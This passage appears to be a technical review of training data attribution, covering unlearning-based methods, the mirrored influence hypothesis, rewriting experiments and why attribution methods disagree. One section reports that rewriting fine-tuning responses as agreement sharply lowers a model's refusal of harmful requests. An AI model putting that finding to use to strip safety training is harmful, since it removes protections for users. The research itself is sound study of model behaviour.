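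All models, including the retrained ones, trained for the same number of steps, and the full model skipped one random class in each pass through the data. Permanently leaving out one class therefore raised the share of each other class from a tenth to a ninth. In the previous section's terms, the reference is a removal of the mixture type.

A second test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles. The forget term trained the model to treat a prompt for the unwanted style as if it asked for the same subject in another style. GUDA agreed with retraining on the most influential of 16 styles for 45.6% of 320 pictures, compared with 33.8% for image similarity. GUDA was about five times faster than retraining. Retraining repeated only the fine-tuning, so the retrained models kept whatever Stable Diffusion had already learned about the missing style.

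### Why unlearning the output might work

Unlearning the output measures the effect of the query on the training data, but attribution is meant to measure the effect of the training data on the query. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang et al., 2024) proposes that these two effects are highly correlated. For small changes, the influence function explains why. When the measured behaviour is the loss on the query, the formula combines the loss gradients of the query and the training example through the inverse Hessian. The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the query and the example gives the same number.

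The three-number model shows the extent of this symmetry. The model starts at $t = 4$ and the query is 5. We can take one gradient-ascent step on the loss for a training example and measure the change in the loss for 5, or take the step on the loss for 5 and measure the change in the loss for the training example.

| Example | Step 0.1: unlearn the example | Step 0.1: unlearn the 5 | Step 0.5: unlearn the example | Step 0.5: unlearn the 5 |
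|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 | −0.395 | 0 | −1.875 |
| 3 | −0.095 | −0.095 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 9 | +0.625 | +0.505 | +5.625 | +2.625 |

The two directions nearly agree with the small step. A step of 0.5 happens to reproduce exact removal in this model, but at that step the two directions disagree about which example harms the query most. It is 3 when we unlearn the examples, as it was for exact removal, and 0 when we unlearn the output, 5, as it was for the influence function. Unlearning the output can therefore differ from removal in the same way a small change does, even when the unlearning step is large.

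Ko and colleagues tested their hypothesis by retraining models. They removed training examples and measured the loss on a test example, then added the test example to the training data and measured the loss on the training examples. The linear correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.967 to 0.998 for logistic regression on three image datasets.

Individual effects were too noisy to compare in a small neural network, so Ko and colleagues used 30 groups of training images in which between 0% and 100% of the labels were wrong. The correlations were 0.855 to 0.975. Wrong labels make the differences between groups unusually large, so the correlations are weaker evidence about ordinary data. They also note that existing theory doesn't cover changes as large as adding or removing whole groups.

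The original test adds the query to the training data, which one can do by retraining. Later methods unlearn the query instead. But a model's output usually wasn't in its training data, so retraining without it would produce the same model. Unlearning the output therefore doesn't approximate removing anything from the training data, and interpreting the resulting scores as evidence about training data depends entirely on the mirrored hypothesis. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, accept that the procedure doesn't establish a causal relation from training example to output, and cite the observed correlation to support it.

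### MUCS and its normalised score

Serrà and colleagues call their method MUCS. It unlearns a generated picture as follows:

1. Measure the average loss of the same network with random, untrained parameters. This "null loss" stands for knowing nothing.
2. Copy the trained model and continue training it on the training data. In the same steps, use gradient ascent to raise its loss on the generated picture.
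3. Clamp the picture's loss at the null loss, so that the model gains nothing from pushing it higher, and stop when the average reaches 95% of the null loss.
4. For each training image, compute the losses of the original and the unlearned model, $L_1$ and $L_2$, on the same 100 samples of noise.

The score is the average over those samples of

$$\frac{L_2 - L_1}{|L_2| + |L_1| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive score means that unlearning the picture made the model worse at the training image, which by the mirrored hypothesis means that the image supports the picture. The division makes the same change count for more when the original loss was low. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a score of about 0.33, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives only 0.09.

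The symmetry of the influence function applies to the plain difference $L_2 - L_1$, and dividing that difference by the size of the losses can change the ranking. Serrà and colleagues justify the division empirically. On COCO, a dataset of captioned photos, using the plain difference instead lowered their measure of performance by 5.7%. Using different noise for the two models lowered it by 19%, since the loss of a diffusion model varies a lot with the noise.

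For that measure, they generated 20 pictures and removed the 2% of the training data that scored highest for each, up to 40% of the data in total. They retrained from scratch, generated the pictures again from the same starting noise, and repeated the experiment six times. If the removed images mattered, the new pictures should resemble the originals less than they do after random removal. The table gives the AUC for telling the two cases apart, averaged over four measures of similarity. An AUC of 0.5 means the selected data mattered no more than random data.

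| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Image similarity (CLIP) | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Unlearning method of Ko and colleagues | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |

This is good evidence that MUCS finds images that matter, but not that its scores have the right size or order. The data selected for all 20 pictures was also removed together, so a picture may change partly because of data selected for another one. The methods in the top and bottom rows both unlearn the output and rest on the same hypothesis, but on CIFAR-10 one is the best in the comparison and the other is barely better than chance.

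### DABGO and movement in both directions

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, apply the reverse direction to text. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of a language model. It takes ten gradient-ascent steps on a generated text with one copy and ten gradient-descent steps with the other. The steps are smaller for parameters that matter a lot to the training data, which is meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. The score of training passage $x$ is

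$$\big|\,\ell(x;\theta_{\text{descent}}) - \ell(x;\theta_{\text{ascent}})\,\big|.$$

Because of the absolute value, the score has no sign. A passage that made the text more likely can get the same score as one that made it less likely, and converting the score afterwards can't recover the difference.

Berdoz and colleagues suggest that ascent and descent capture complementary signals. Another reason to use both is that the errors from the curvature of the loss cancel when one change is subtracted from the other. In the three-number model, an ascent step of 0.1 on the query 5 changes the loss on the example 0 by −0.395, and a descent step changes it by +0.405. Half the difference is exactly 0.4, the size of the first-order effect.

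The DABGO paper describes experiments on two small language models trained from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. The main test is to take one training step on the highest-scoring passages and measure the percentage change, in either direction, in the probability of the generated text. With the top three Wikipedia passages, the change was 101% for DABGO, 83% for ascent alone and 23% for descent alone. With only the top passage, BM25, a standard word-matching search method, did better than DABGO (159% against 134%). With the top 20 Gutenberg passages, the change was 471% for DABGO and 259% for the best alternative.

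This test gives the passages extra weight for one step, so it is closer to gradient similarity than to removal. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the Gutenberg model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data. Leaving out the passages DABGO chose raised the loss on the generated text more than leaving out those the other methods chose. They did this for only four generated texts, so the result is encouraging but weak.

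### How much depends on the way of unlearning

Retraining without a group of training examples requires few new decisions, since the original training recipe already exists. Unlearning requires choosing a loss that makes the model forget the group, a way to preserve everything else, and a point at which to stop. One objection to unlearning is that the scores may reflect these choices as much as the data.

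GUDA's agreement with retraining depends on how the unlearning is done. When Murata and colleagues replaced the forget term with one from a method for erasing concepts, agreement on the top class fell from 72.7% to 61.9%. Giving the forget term a tenth of its usual weight lowered agreement to 52.0%, and halving the length of the unlearning lowered it to 61.0%.

They reply by checking their results against retraining. Running the unlearning for more than 20 passes through the data made little difference, and agreement stayed between 71.7% and 72.8% for up to 50 passes. The number of similar images in the forget term hardly mattered either. They acknowledge that the preservation term pulls the result away from the retrained model, and that they have no formal bound on the error. The check is convincing where retraining is possible, but attribution by unlearning is most useful for models that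 nobody can afford to retrain, and users of those models have no retrained versions to tune the settings against.

Plain gradient ascent can also damage much more than its target. In *GUARD* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), it reduced a language model's score on questions the model was supposed to keep answering to 0.18 out of 100, measured by overlap with the correct answers. Taking smaller steps on examples whose gradients aligned with those of the retained data gave a score of 22.40. If unlearning a document breaks the whole model, the document gets a large attribution score for nearly every behaviour, including ones it had nothing to do with.

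Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that a model's training history also matters. They consider two models that train on the same datasets in different orders, then unlearn the same data using only gradients on that data. For linear regression with more parameters than examples, they prove that the two models' predictions diverge exponentially as unlearning continues. In the three-number model, the same divergence occurs because each ascent step of size 0.1 on an example multiplies the model's distance from that example by 1.1, so the distance between any two models also grows by a factor of 1.1.

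The proof compares both unlearned models with a single retrained model. For attribution, it would be fairer to compare each with a model retrained in its own training order. The method would still fail, because the two retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep moving apart, so at least one unlearned model must eventually fail to match its retrained counterpart.

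Yu and colleagues saw similar effects in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned the dataset that taught it to refuse harmful requests. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. Used as an attribution score, this drop would make the safety data look about five times as influential in the first case as in the second. Some of that gap could reflect a real difference between the models, but the most recent data is unlikely to have mattered least.

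Their argument explicitly excludes methods that use the retained data, as both GUDA and MUCS do. MUCS also uses the null loss to decide when to stop, so the amount of unlearning can vary from picture to picture. On COCO, replacing the null loss with a fixed number of steps lowered the AUC by 4.2%, and raising or lowering the strength of the gradient ascent by half lowered it by about 3%. These effects are fairly small, but the stopping point is still a convention. A model that had not been trained on pictures of this kind would still have learned about edges and shapes, and would do better than an untrained network. MUCS therefore removes more than the influential training images probably contributed, which is another reason to trust its ranking more than the size of its scores.

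### Rewriting the example

Deleting an example and doubling its weight both leave its content unchanged. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that when these changes have little effect, the example may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or its weight may be the wrong thing to change. They tried to distinguish these explanations by applying different changes to the same examples.

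Luo and colleagues studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 fine-tuning examples. They used influence functions to score each example for its effect on the probability of abstaining on 300 unanswerable questions, then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each group making up 2.5% of the data. One high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines to give it.

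For each selection, they fine-tuned the original model again in four ways, with the data in the same order each time:

- without the selected examples,
- with their weight doubled,
- with their responses replaced by stock phrases that decline to answer,
- with their responses replaced by stock phrases that agree to the request.

The instructions in the examples stayed the same. Randomly selected examples went through the same changes as a control.

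Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither reliably did better than the same change to random examples, and abstention sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Using other weights, or selecting half or twice as many examples, gave no consistent pattern.

Rewriting had much larger effects. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after Luo and colleagues rewrote responses so that they declined to answer.

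| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the selected examples raised abstention by 7 to 21 percentage points, while rewriting random ones raised it by at most 5.5 points. Replacing the responses with agreement lowered abstention, and both effects generally grew with the number of examples. The gains were largest for the kinds of question used to compute the scores, so the models had not simply learned to refuse everything. However, Qwen3.5-2B's abstentions became less accurate. The question was unanswerable in 74.6% of them before the change and 63.8% after rewriting the lowest-scoring examples.

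Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, with refusal of harmful requests as the behavior. On one set of harmful prompts, the unchanged model scored 79.2, where higher means safer.

| Change | Highest-scoring examples | Lowest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Delete | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
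| Rewrite as agreement | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |

Doubling the highest-scoring examples and deleting the lowest-scoring ones both made the model slightly less safe, although each should have made it safer. Deleting random examples had a larger effect than either.

Most of the effect in the last row came from the new responses rather than the selection of examples, since rewriting random examples as agreement did almost as much damage as rewriting the highest-scoring ones. The selection mattered more on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the score fell from 84.1 to 41.6 after rewriting the highest-scoring examples and to 63.1 after rewriting random ones. Rewriting examples as refusals also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

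### What a rewriting effect measures

It would be tempting to read these results as the influence function's prediction finally coming true at a larger scale. Luo and colleagues reject this reading, because rewriting changes the example's gradient and is therefore not a finite version of the change that the influence function describes. If we follow Koh and Liang and treat rewriting as moving weight from the old version to the new one, the predicted change in behaviour is

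$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\text{influence of the new version} - \text{influence of the old version}\big].$$

The original score gives only the second term. In the three-number model, changing the 9 to 12 raises $t$ by 1 and changing it to 6 lowers $t$ by 1, even though the score of the 9 is the same in both cases.

This also explains why rewriting either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples raised abstention, even though changing the weights of the two groups should have had opposite effects. Luo and colleagues computed the influence of the rewritten responses while holding the model and its Hessian fixed. The scores rose in both groups, and those of the lowest-scoring examples went from negative to positive.

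The original scores still helped identify which examples to rewrite. On OLMo2-1B, rewriting examples selected by influence functions had larger and more lasting effects than rewriting those selected by other attribution methods or by their loss. When responses were rewritten to decline, selecting examples by the magnitude of the score, regardless of sign, worked about as well. Another comparison selected the examples that appeared most strongly unanswerable based on the model's internal state. Rewriting these to agree worked well at first, but rewriting them to decline had little effect, probably because many of their responses already declined.

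An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour can therefore use a rewriting experiment to learn which examples are worth editing. But the experiment is poor evidence of what those examples contributed in their original form. Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples raised abstention in all four models, but the increase came from the new responses.

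## Whether methods disagree through error or because they answer different questions

Attribution methods often rank the same training examples differently for the same model and query. This may be because at least one method is inaccurate, or because each correctly measures something different about the examples.

If methods disagree because of approximation error, their rankings should converge as the approximations improve, and methods computed exactly should agree. If they disagree because they answer different questions, the disagreement remains even when they are computed exactly. Chance may also cause disagreement, but *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found that averaging over more runs reduces its effect.

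### Better approximations

There is good evidence that error matters. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) compared Hessian approximations in a controlled classification experiment and found that better approximations consistently gave better influence scores. This result wasn't guaranteed, because influence functions are derived under assumptions that neural networks often violate, and a more accurate Hessian doesn't make those assumptions true.

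*Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples, even in logistic regression, when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. In the three-number model, the estimate was too small because it left out the curvature lost when the 9 was removed. In a model with many parameters, a single example can supply much of the curvature in some direction even when the dataset is large. The paper proposes a rescaled version of influence functions to correct the underestimate.

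A closer approximation doesn't always improve attribution, though. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests several treatments of curvature in language models. It leaves out a correction that should in theory bring one of them closer to the true curvature, because the correction did not clearly improve attribution. The remaining inaccuracy may have little to do with curvature, or the correction may have been too small to matter.

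### Exact answers that disagree

To test whether exact answers disagree, we need a model for which computing them is feasible. Li and colleagues used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a collection of small photos of clothing, with a weak penalty on large parameters. The training loss then has only one minimum, and they solved for it until the gradient was smaller than $10^{-12}$. Their answers therefore contain no randomness from training and almost no numerical error.

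Each run used 20,000 training images, 1,000 of which were ranked for each of 1,000 queries. The experiment changed one part of the specification at a time and was repeated with three random samples of the data.

The table reports agreement as Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings have about 0. A $\tau$ of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are in the same order. The table also gives the overlap between the top 5% of each ranking and the share of examples whose scores have the same sign.

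| Part that changes | Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ | Top-5% overlap | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Measured behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.820 |
| Measured behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.792 | 0.569 |
| Perturbation | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.784 |
| Perturbation | Removal and extra weight of 0.0001 | 0.964 | 0.899 | 0.782 |
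| Perturbation | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.775 |
| Perturbation | Removal and extra weight of 0.01 | 0.842 | 0.683 | 0.763 |
| Perturbation | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.749 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.992 |
| Training process | One step and re-optimisation (inverse Hessian) | 0.043 | 0.384 | 0.517 |

The soft margin rises whenever the loss falls, so the two rank examples identically once the sign of the loss is reversed. (The positive $\tau$ implies that Li and colleagues reversed it.) The hard margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other answers, and it ranks the examples somewhat differently. The ranking by the correct answer's logit alone differs much more, because it ignores the other answers. If the correct answer's logit rises from 5 to 6 while the only other answer's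 logit rises from 3 to 5, the hard margin shrinks from 2 to 1. An example that causes this change therefore supports the correct answer when measured by its logit, but undermines it when measured by the hard margin.

The perturbation results are less dramatic than they look. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, each image has a weight of 0.00005, so the extra weights range from a fifth of a copy to 2,000 copies. Removing an image and adding a fifth of a copy give almost the same ranking, with 99% of pairs in the same order. Agreement falls to 0.771 only when deleting one copy is compared with adding 2,000.

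In this model, removing an example and giving it slightly more weight produce nearly the same ranking. The experiment shows that exact answers to different questions can produce different rankings, but not that this explains why influence functions and retraining disagree in practice, because people don't add 2,000 copies of an image to measure the effect of one copy.

The difference between one step and re-optimisation is far larger. Their $\tau$ is near zero, even though both start from the same trained model and the same gradients. In the three-number model, they always ranked the examples by their effect on $t$ in the same order, because that model has only one parameter, so its loss can't be steep in one direction and flat in another.

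A model with two parameters shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose the measured behaviour rises by 1 for each unit increase in either parameter. One training step on example A raises the first parameter by 3 and lowers the second by 1. One step on example B lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 2. So one step on A raises the behaviour by 2, and one step on B raises it by 1.

Now suppose the training loss has a curvature of 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. Re-optimisation divides each push by the curvature in its direction, so the pushes on the second parameter count ten times as much.

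| Example | Score from one step | Score from re-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| B | −1 + 2 = +1 | −1 + 20 = +19 |

The order of the examples reverses, and so does the sign of A. Both scores are exact. One measures the immediate effect of training on the example a little more, and the other measures the effect once the model has settled.

Li and colleagues calculated the re-optimised response with a damping constant of 0.01, so it differs slightly from the response of the original objective. But damping makes the directions more alike, which brings the ranking closer to that of a single step. Without damping, the two rankings would probably have agreed no better.

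The other columns show that one step and re-optimisation agree considerably on the top examples, despite the near-zero $\tau$. Their top lists share 38% of their examples, compared with about 5% for two unrelated rankings, although the rest of the order is almost unrelated. With 2,000 added copies, 89% of all pairs are in the same order as for removal, but the top lists share only 59% of their examples.

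### Error when the question stays the same

In a second set of tests, Li and colleagues kept the specification fixed and compared an approximation with the exact answer to the same question.

For the one-step process, they took a real training step on an example, measured the change in behaviour, and compared it with the change predicted from the gradients. They used ten step sizes from 0.01 to 1. The measured and predicted rankings agreed less as the step grew for the loss and the hard margin, but agreement stayed high for the logit. In logistic regression, the logit is a linear function of the parameters, so the gradient predicts its change exactly at any step size.

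For re-optimisation, they gave an example extra weight, found the new minimum with Newton's method, and compared the result with the prediction from the undamped inverse Hessian. The agreement again fell as the extra weight grew from 0.00001 to 0.1. They found the same pattern in a neural network.

This error appears in the three-number model when the measured behaviour is the loss on the query 5. At zero extra weight, the scores of 0, 3 and 9 are +4, +1 and −5, so the 9 ranks last. As we add weight to the 9, $t$ first moves towards 5 and the loss falls, as predicted, but then $t$ passes 5 and the loss rises again. Three added copies of the 9 give $t$ = 6.5, and three added copies of the 3 give $t$ = 3.5. Both are 1.5 away from 5, so the loss is the same. Beyond three copies, the 9 raises the loss more than the 3 does, so the straight-line ranking is wrong to place the 9 below the 3.

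These results show disagreement through error as firmly as the earlier ones show disagreement because the methods answer different questions. But whether a disagreement counts as error depends on what the method is meant to estimate. In the logistic regression, removal ranks the images almost exactly as a tiny extra weight does, and the inverse Hessian predicts the response to a tiny extra weight. So the inverse-Hessian ranking should differ from the ranking for 2,000 added copies about as much as the removal ranking does. The gap between removal and 2,000 copies in the first set of tests exists because the two rankings answer different questions. Nearly the same gap counts as approximation error in the second set, where the inverse Hessian is meant to predict the effect of adding the 2,000 copies.

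Whether a disagreement between methods is an error or the result of answering different questions depends on the quantity they are meant to estimate. If a paper doesn't state that quantity, readers can't tell which it is.

### The same order with different signs

Removal and the smallest extra weight rank the FashionMNIST examples almost identically, but their signs differ for 21.6% of them, as the last column of the table shows. Opposite sign conventions can't be the reason, because Li and colleagues adjusted the signs so that positive scores would mean the same thing in both cases. Without this adjustment, $\tau$ would have been close to −1. They report the sign agreement but don't explain it.

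Small random errors could flip the signs of scores near zero, but they would do so in both directions. Suppose 10.8% of the examples went from positive to negative and another 10.8% went from negative to positive. Any pair with one example from each group would be in opposite orders in the two rankings, and these pairs would make up 2.3% of all pairs. A $\tau$ of 0.980 allows only 1% of pairs to be in opposite orders, so the flips for a given query must go mostly one way.

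A constant shift in the scores would have exactly this effect. Most training images probably have little effect on any one query, so even a small constant could change many signs. The shift probably arises because, in a model with a penalty, removal may renormalise the remaining weights, as described in the section on data distributions. The sign agreement also falls only from 0.784 to 0.749 while the extra weight grows 10,000-fold, which suggests a cause unrelated to the size of the change. This explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't state how the code normalises the loss after a removal.

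Continued training can't be the cause here because the model was already at its minimum. It may well be the cause in the second experiment, where Li and colleagues trained a small neural network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos and compared rankings of 500 training photos.

| Part that changes | Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ | Top-5% overlap | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
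| Measured behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.501 | 0.693 | 0.746 |
| Perturbation | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | −0.052 | 0.096 | 0.051 |
| Perturbation | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.111 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Training process | One step and re-optimisation (inverse Hessian) | 0.058 | 0.283 | 0.529 |

The results for the measured behaviour and the training process resemble those for logistic regression, but the results for the perturbation don't. Removing an example and giving it extra weight now produce almost unrelated rankings, and the signs of the two scores agree for only 5% to 11% of examples. Unrelated scores would normally agree in sign about half the time, so something is systematically making the signs differ.

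Both perturbations re-optimised the trained network locally. That network had probably not reached a minimum, in which case every score includes a shared change from further training. Wei and colleagues subtract this change from their own scores.

Suppose further training raises the behaviour on a query by 1, and two examples contribute small effects of their own.

| Example | Its own effect | Change without it | Removal score, with the sign flipped | Change with an extra copy |
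|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | +0.99 | −0.99 | +1.01 |
| B | 0.02 | +0.98 | −0.98 | +1.02 |

Both examples support the behaviour, and both perturbations rank B above A. But flipping the sign of the removal score also flips the common change, so the signs disagree for both examples. The signs agree only when an example's own effect is larger than the common change. Adding more weight produces larger effects, which fits the rise in sign agreement from 0.051 to 0.111.

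This explanation is also an inference, and it accounts only for the signs. Adding a constant to every score for a query can't change $\tau$, so the near-zero values must have another cause. For a model at a well-behaved minimum, removing an example and giving it a small extra weight should produce nearly the same ranking, because both approximate the same derivative. An extra weight of 0.001 amounts to ten copies in this dataset, and in the logistic regression even 20 copies gave a $\tau$ of 0.914.

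The network may respond so irregularly that removing a photo and giving it extra weight have unrelated effects. Or each re-optimisation may have stopped at a slightly different point, and this variation may have been larger than the effect of one photo. Li and colleagues solved the logistic regression to a very fine tolerance but give no equivalent figure for the network. Re-optimising several times without any perturbation would show how much the results vary, and subtracting the average change would remove what is common to every run. Until someone does this, the near-zero $\tau$ is weak evidence that removal and extra weight measure different things in a neural network.

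### Twelve methods on language models

Exact references like those for logistic regression are mostly out of reach for large language models. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, instead measured how far methods agree with each other. They compared 12 methods from four families:

- **Gradients:** the raw gradients, gradients scaled to equal length, gradients adjusted as the Adam optimiser would adjust them, and gradients adjusted by an approximate inverse Hessian.
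- **Internal states:** the model's state at the last token, the average state over all tokens, and a summary of its attention patterns.
- **Embeddings:** text descriptions from two separate models built to measure similarity of meaning.
- **Word overlap:** three standard ways of matching documents by the words they share.

They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. They then compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models, using three measures.

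*Representational alignment* compares the information that goes into the scores. Each method represents a document as a list of numbers, and these lists determine how similar any two documents are under that method. Two methods are aligned if the same documents are similar under both. The main version of this measure ranges from 0 to 1.

*Functional alignment* compares the two methods' final scores. It is the rank correlation between their scores over the training documents, computed for each query and then averaged.

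*Cross-method predictability* measures how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. For each query, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents. They fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the pairs, using only the difference between the first method's scores for the two documents to predict the second method's ranking. They then measured the regression's accuracy on the remaining pairs, where guessing gives 0.5.

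Methods mostly agreed with others in their own family. Representational alignment was strong within the gradient and embedding families, but rank correlations were only moderate. Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only within families. Across families, most pairings did better than guessing, but only those between word overlap and embeddings exceeded 0.65. Agreement could be poor even within a family, as with the Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients, which had a predictability of 0.56 on general instructions, 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other tasks.

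These groupings were fairly stable. Schoenegger and Roth arranged the methods into trees by similarity, and the trees for different models and tasks had average correlations of 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the measure of agreement. Disagreement between families is therefore unlikely to be mostly due to chance. It could still be due to error, because a biased approximation can produce the same wrong ranking in every model.

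They also inspected 60 sets of neighbouring documents to see what the methods were responding to. Word matching often picked up recurring instruction templates, such as requests to answer as a particular persona. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents by the structure of the response. Some put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated.

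### High predictability with low correlation

Schoenegger and Roth found that plain gradients and Hessian-adjusted gradients had high representational alignment and high predictability but negligible rank correlation, which seems contradictory. They interpret this to mean that the Hessian changes the overall assignment of scores but preserves which of two documents is more relevant.

The two scores may also disagree because their signs have opposite meanings. The plain-gradient score is the product of the query's gradient and the training document's gradient, with no minus sign, so a positive score means that training on the document lowers the query loss. The printed formula for the Hessian-adjusted score has a minus sign, so a positive score means that training on the document raises the query loss. The paper describes the most positive scores as the most helpful, which fits only the first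 formula, and it doesn't state whether the two scores followed the same sign convention when they were correlated.

A missing sign change would not affect two of the three measures. Representational alignment would stay the same because it compares the documents' descriptions, and the minus sign appears only in the final score. Predictability would stay the same because the fitted regression can have a negative weight. If one method always ranks documents in the reverse order of another, a negative weight reverses the order and the regression predicts every pair correctly.

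The design of the regression also casts doubt on the paper's interpretation. With only one input and no intercept, the regression can do little more than keep the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy on a query is therefore approximately

$$\frac{1 + |\tau|}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation between the two methods' scores for that query. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about +0.5 or −0.5, and 0.65 corresponds to +0.3 or −0.3. A ranking is just a complete set of pairwise choices, so two methods can't agree on most random pairs for a query while having unrelated rankings for it.

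High predictability and a low average correlation can occur together if the two methods' rankings agree for some queries and reverse for others, because the positive and negative correlations cancel. A consistent sign error would make the average strongly negative. Publishing the sign convention and the correlations for individual queries would show what happened. For now, the low correlation between plain and Hessian-adjusted gradients isn't good evidence of an error or that the methods answer different questions.

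### Agreement is not accuracy

Errors can also make methods agree when their exact answers would differ. To avoid inverting the Hessian, Schoenegger and Roth used the approximation from DataInf, a fast influence method. For each training document, this approximation subtracts the part of a gradient that points along that document's gradient, then averages the results. When gradients point in many different directions, the subtraction removes little, so the adjusted gradient stays close to the original.

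In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the cosine similarity between scores from DataInf and plain gradient similarity was typically above 0.95, and DataInf's match with further training weakened over time just as gradient similarity's did. Yet in the logistic regression, where Li and colleagues could compute the Hessian accurately, the $\tau$ between scores for one step and scores for re-optimisation was only 0.043. An approximate influence function may therefore agree with gradient similarity because it fails to capture the curvature that should make their scores differ.

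Agreement at the top of a ranking can be equally misleading. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, every method retrieved skateboarding scenes as the most influential training images for a generated picture of skateboarding. Some of these methods only compare how pictures look, without using the generative model, so visual similarity is enough to put a plausible image at the top of the list. Those methods did relatively poorly when the experimenters tested their selections by removing those images from the training data.

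Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence of why similarity methods disagree with gradient methods. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had wrong answers and another 500 had mismatched explanations. They scored the examples by the similarity of the model's internal states, then added two pieces of information that gradient methods already use: how the example's label pushes the model's output, and how the output affects the measured behaviour.

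The similarity score alone found the wrong answers no better than chance, with an average precision of 0.100. Adding either piece of information alone usually lowered the precision, but adding both raised it to as much as 0.984. For the mismatched explanations, adding both raised it from 0.102 to at most 0.509. The similarity score had been computed correctly, but it ignored the labels. The improvement depended on which layer supplied the internal states, and at the last layer, adding both gave an average precision of at most 0.557 for the wrong answers.

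### Which disagreements count as error

Showing that a disagreement comes from error requires an exact answer to the question a method is meant to address. The available studies have such answers for only some of the comparisons.

| Disagreement | Most likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and logit, logistic regression | Different questions | Both answers are exact |
| Removal and 2,000 added copies, logistic regression | Different questions | Both answers are exact |
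| One step and re-optimisation, logistic regression | Different questions | Numerical error is small, and damping should make the rankings more alike |
| Straight-line prediction and actual change, same perturbation | Error | The target is the same |
| Signs for removal and extra weight, logistic regression | Different questions (inferred) | The flips go mostly one way, as a constant shift would produce |
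| Rankings for removal and extra weight, CIFAR-10 network | Unknown | Variation between re-optimisations could hide the effect of one photo |
| Plain and Hessian-adjusted gradients, language models | Unknown | The sign convention is unclear, and the Hessian is a rough approximation |
| Gradients and internal similarity, language models | Partly different questions | Similarity ignores the labels, but the study of 12 methods has no exact reference |

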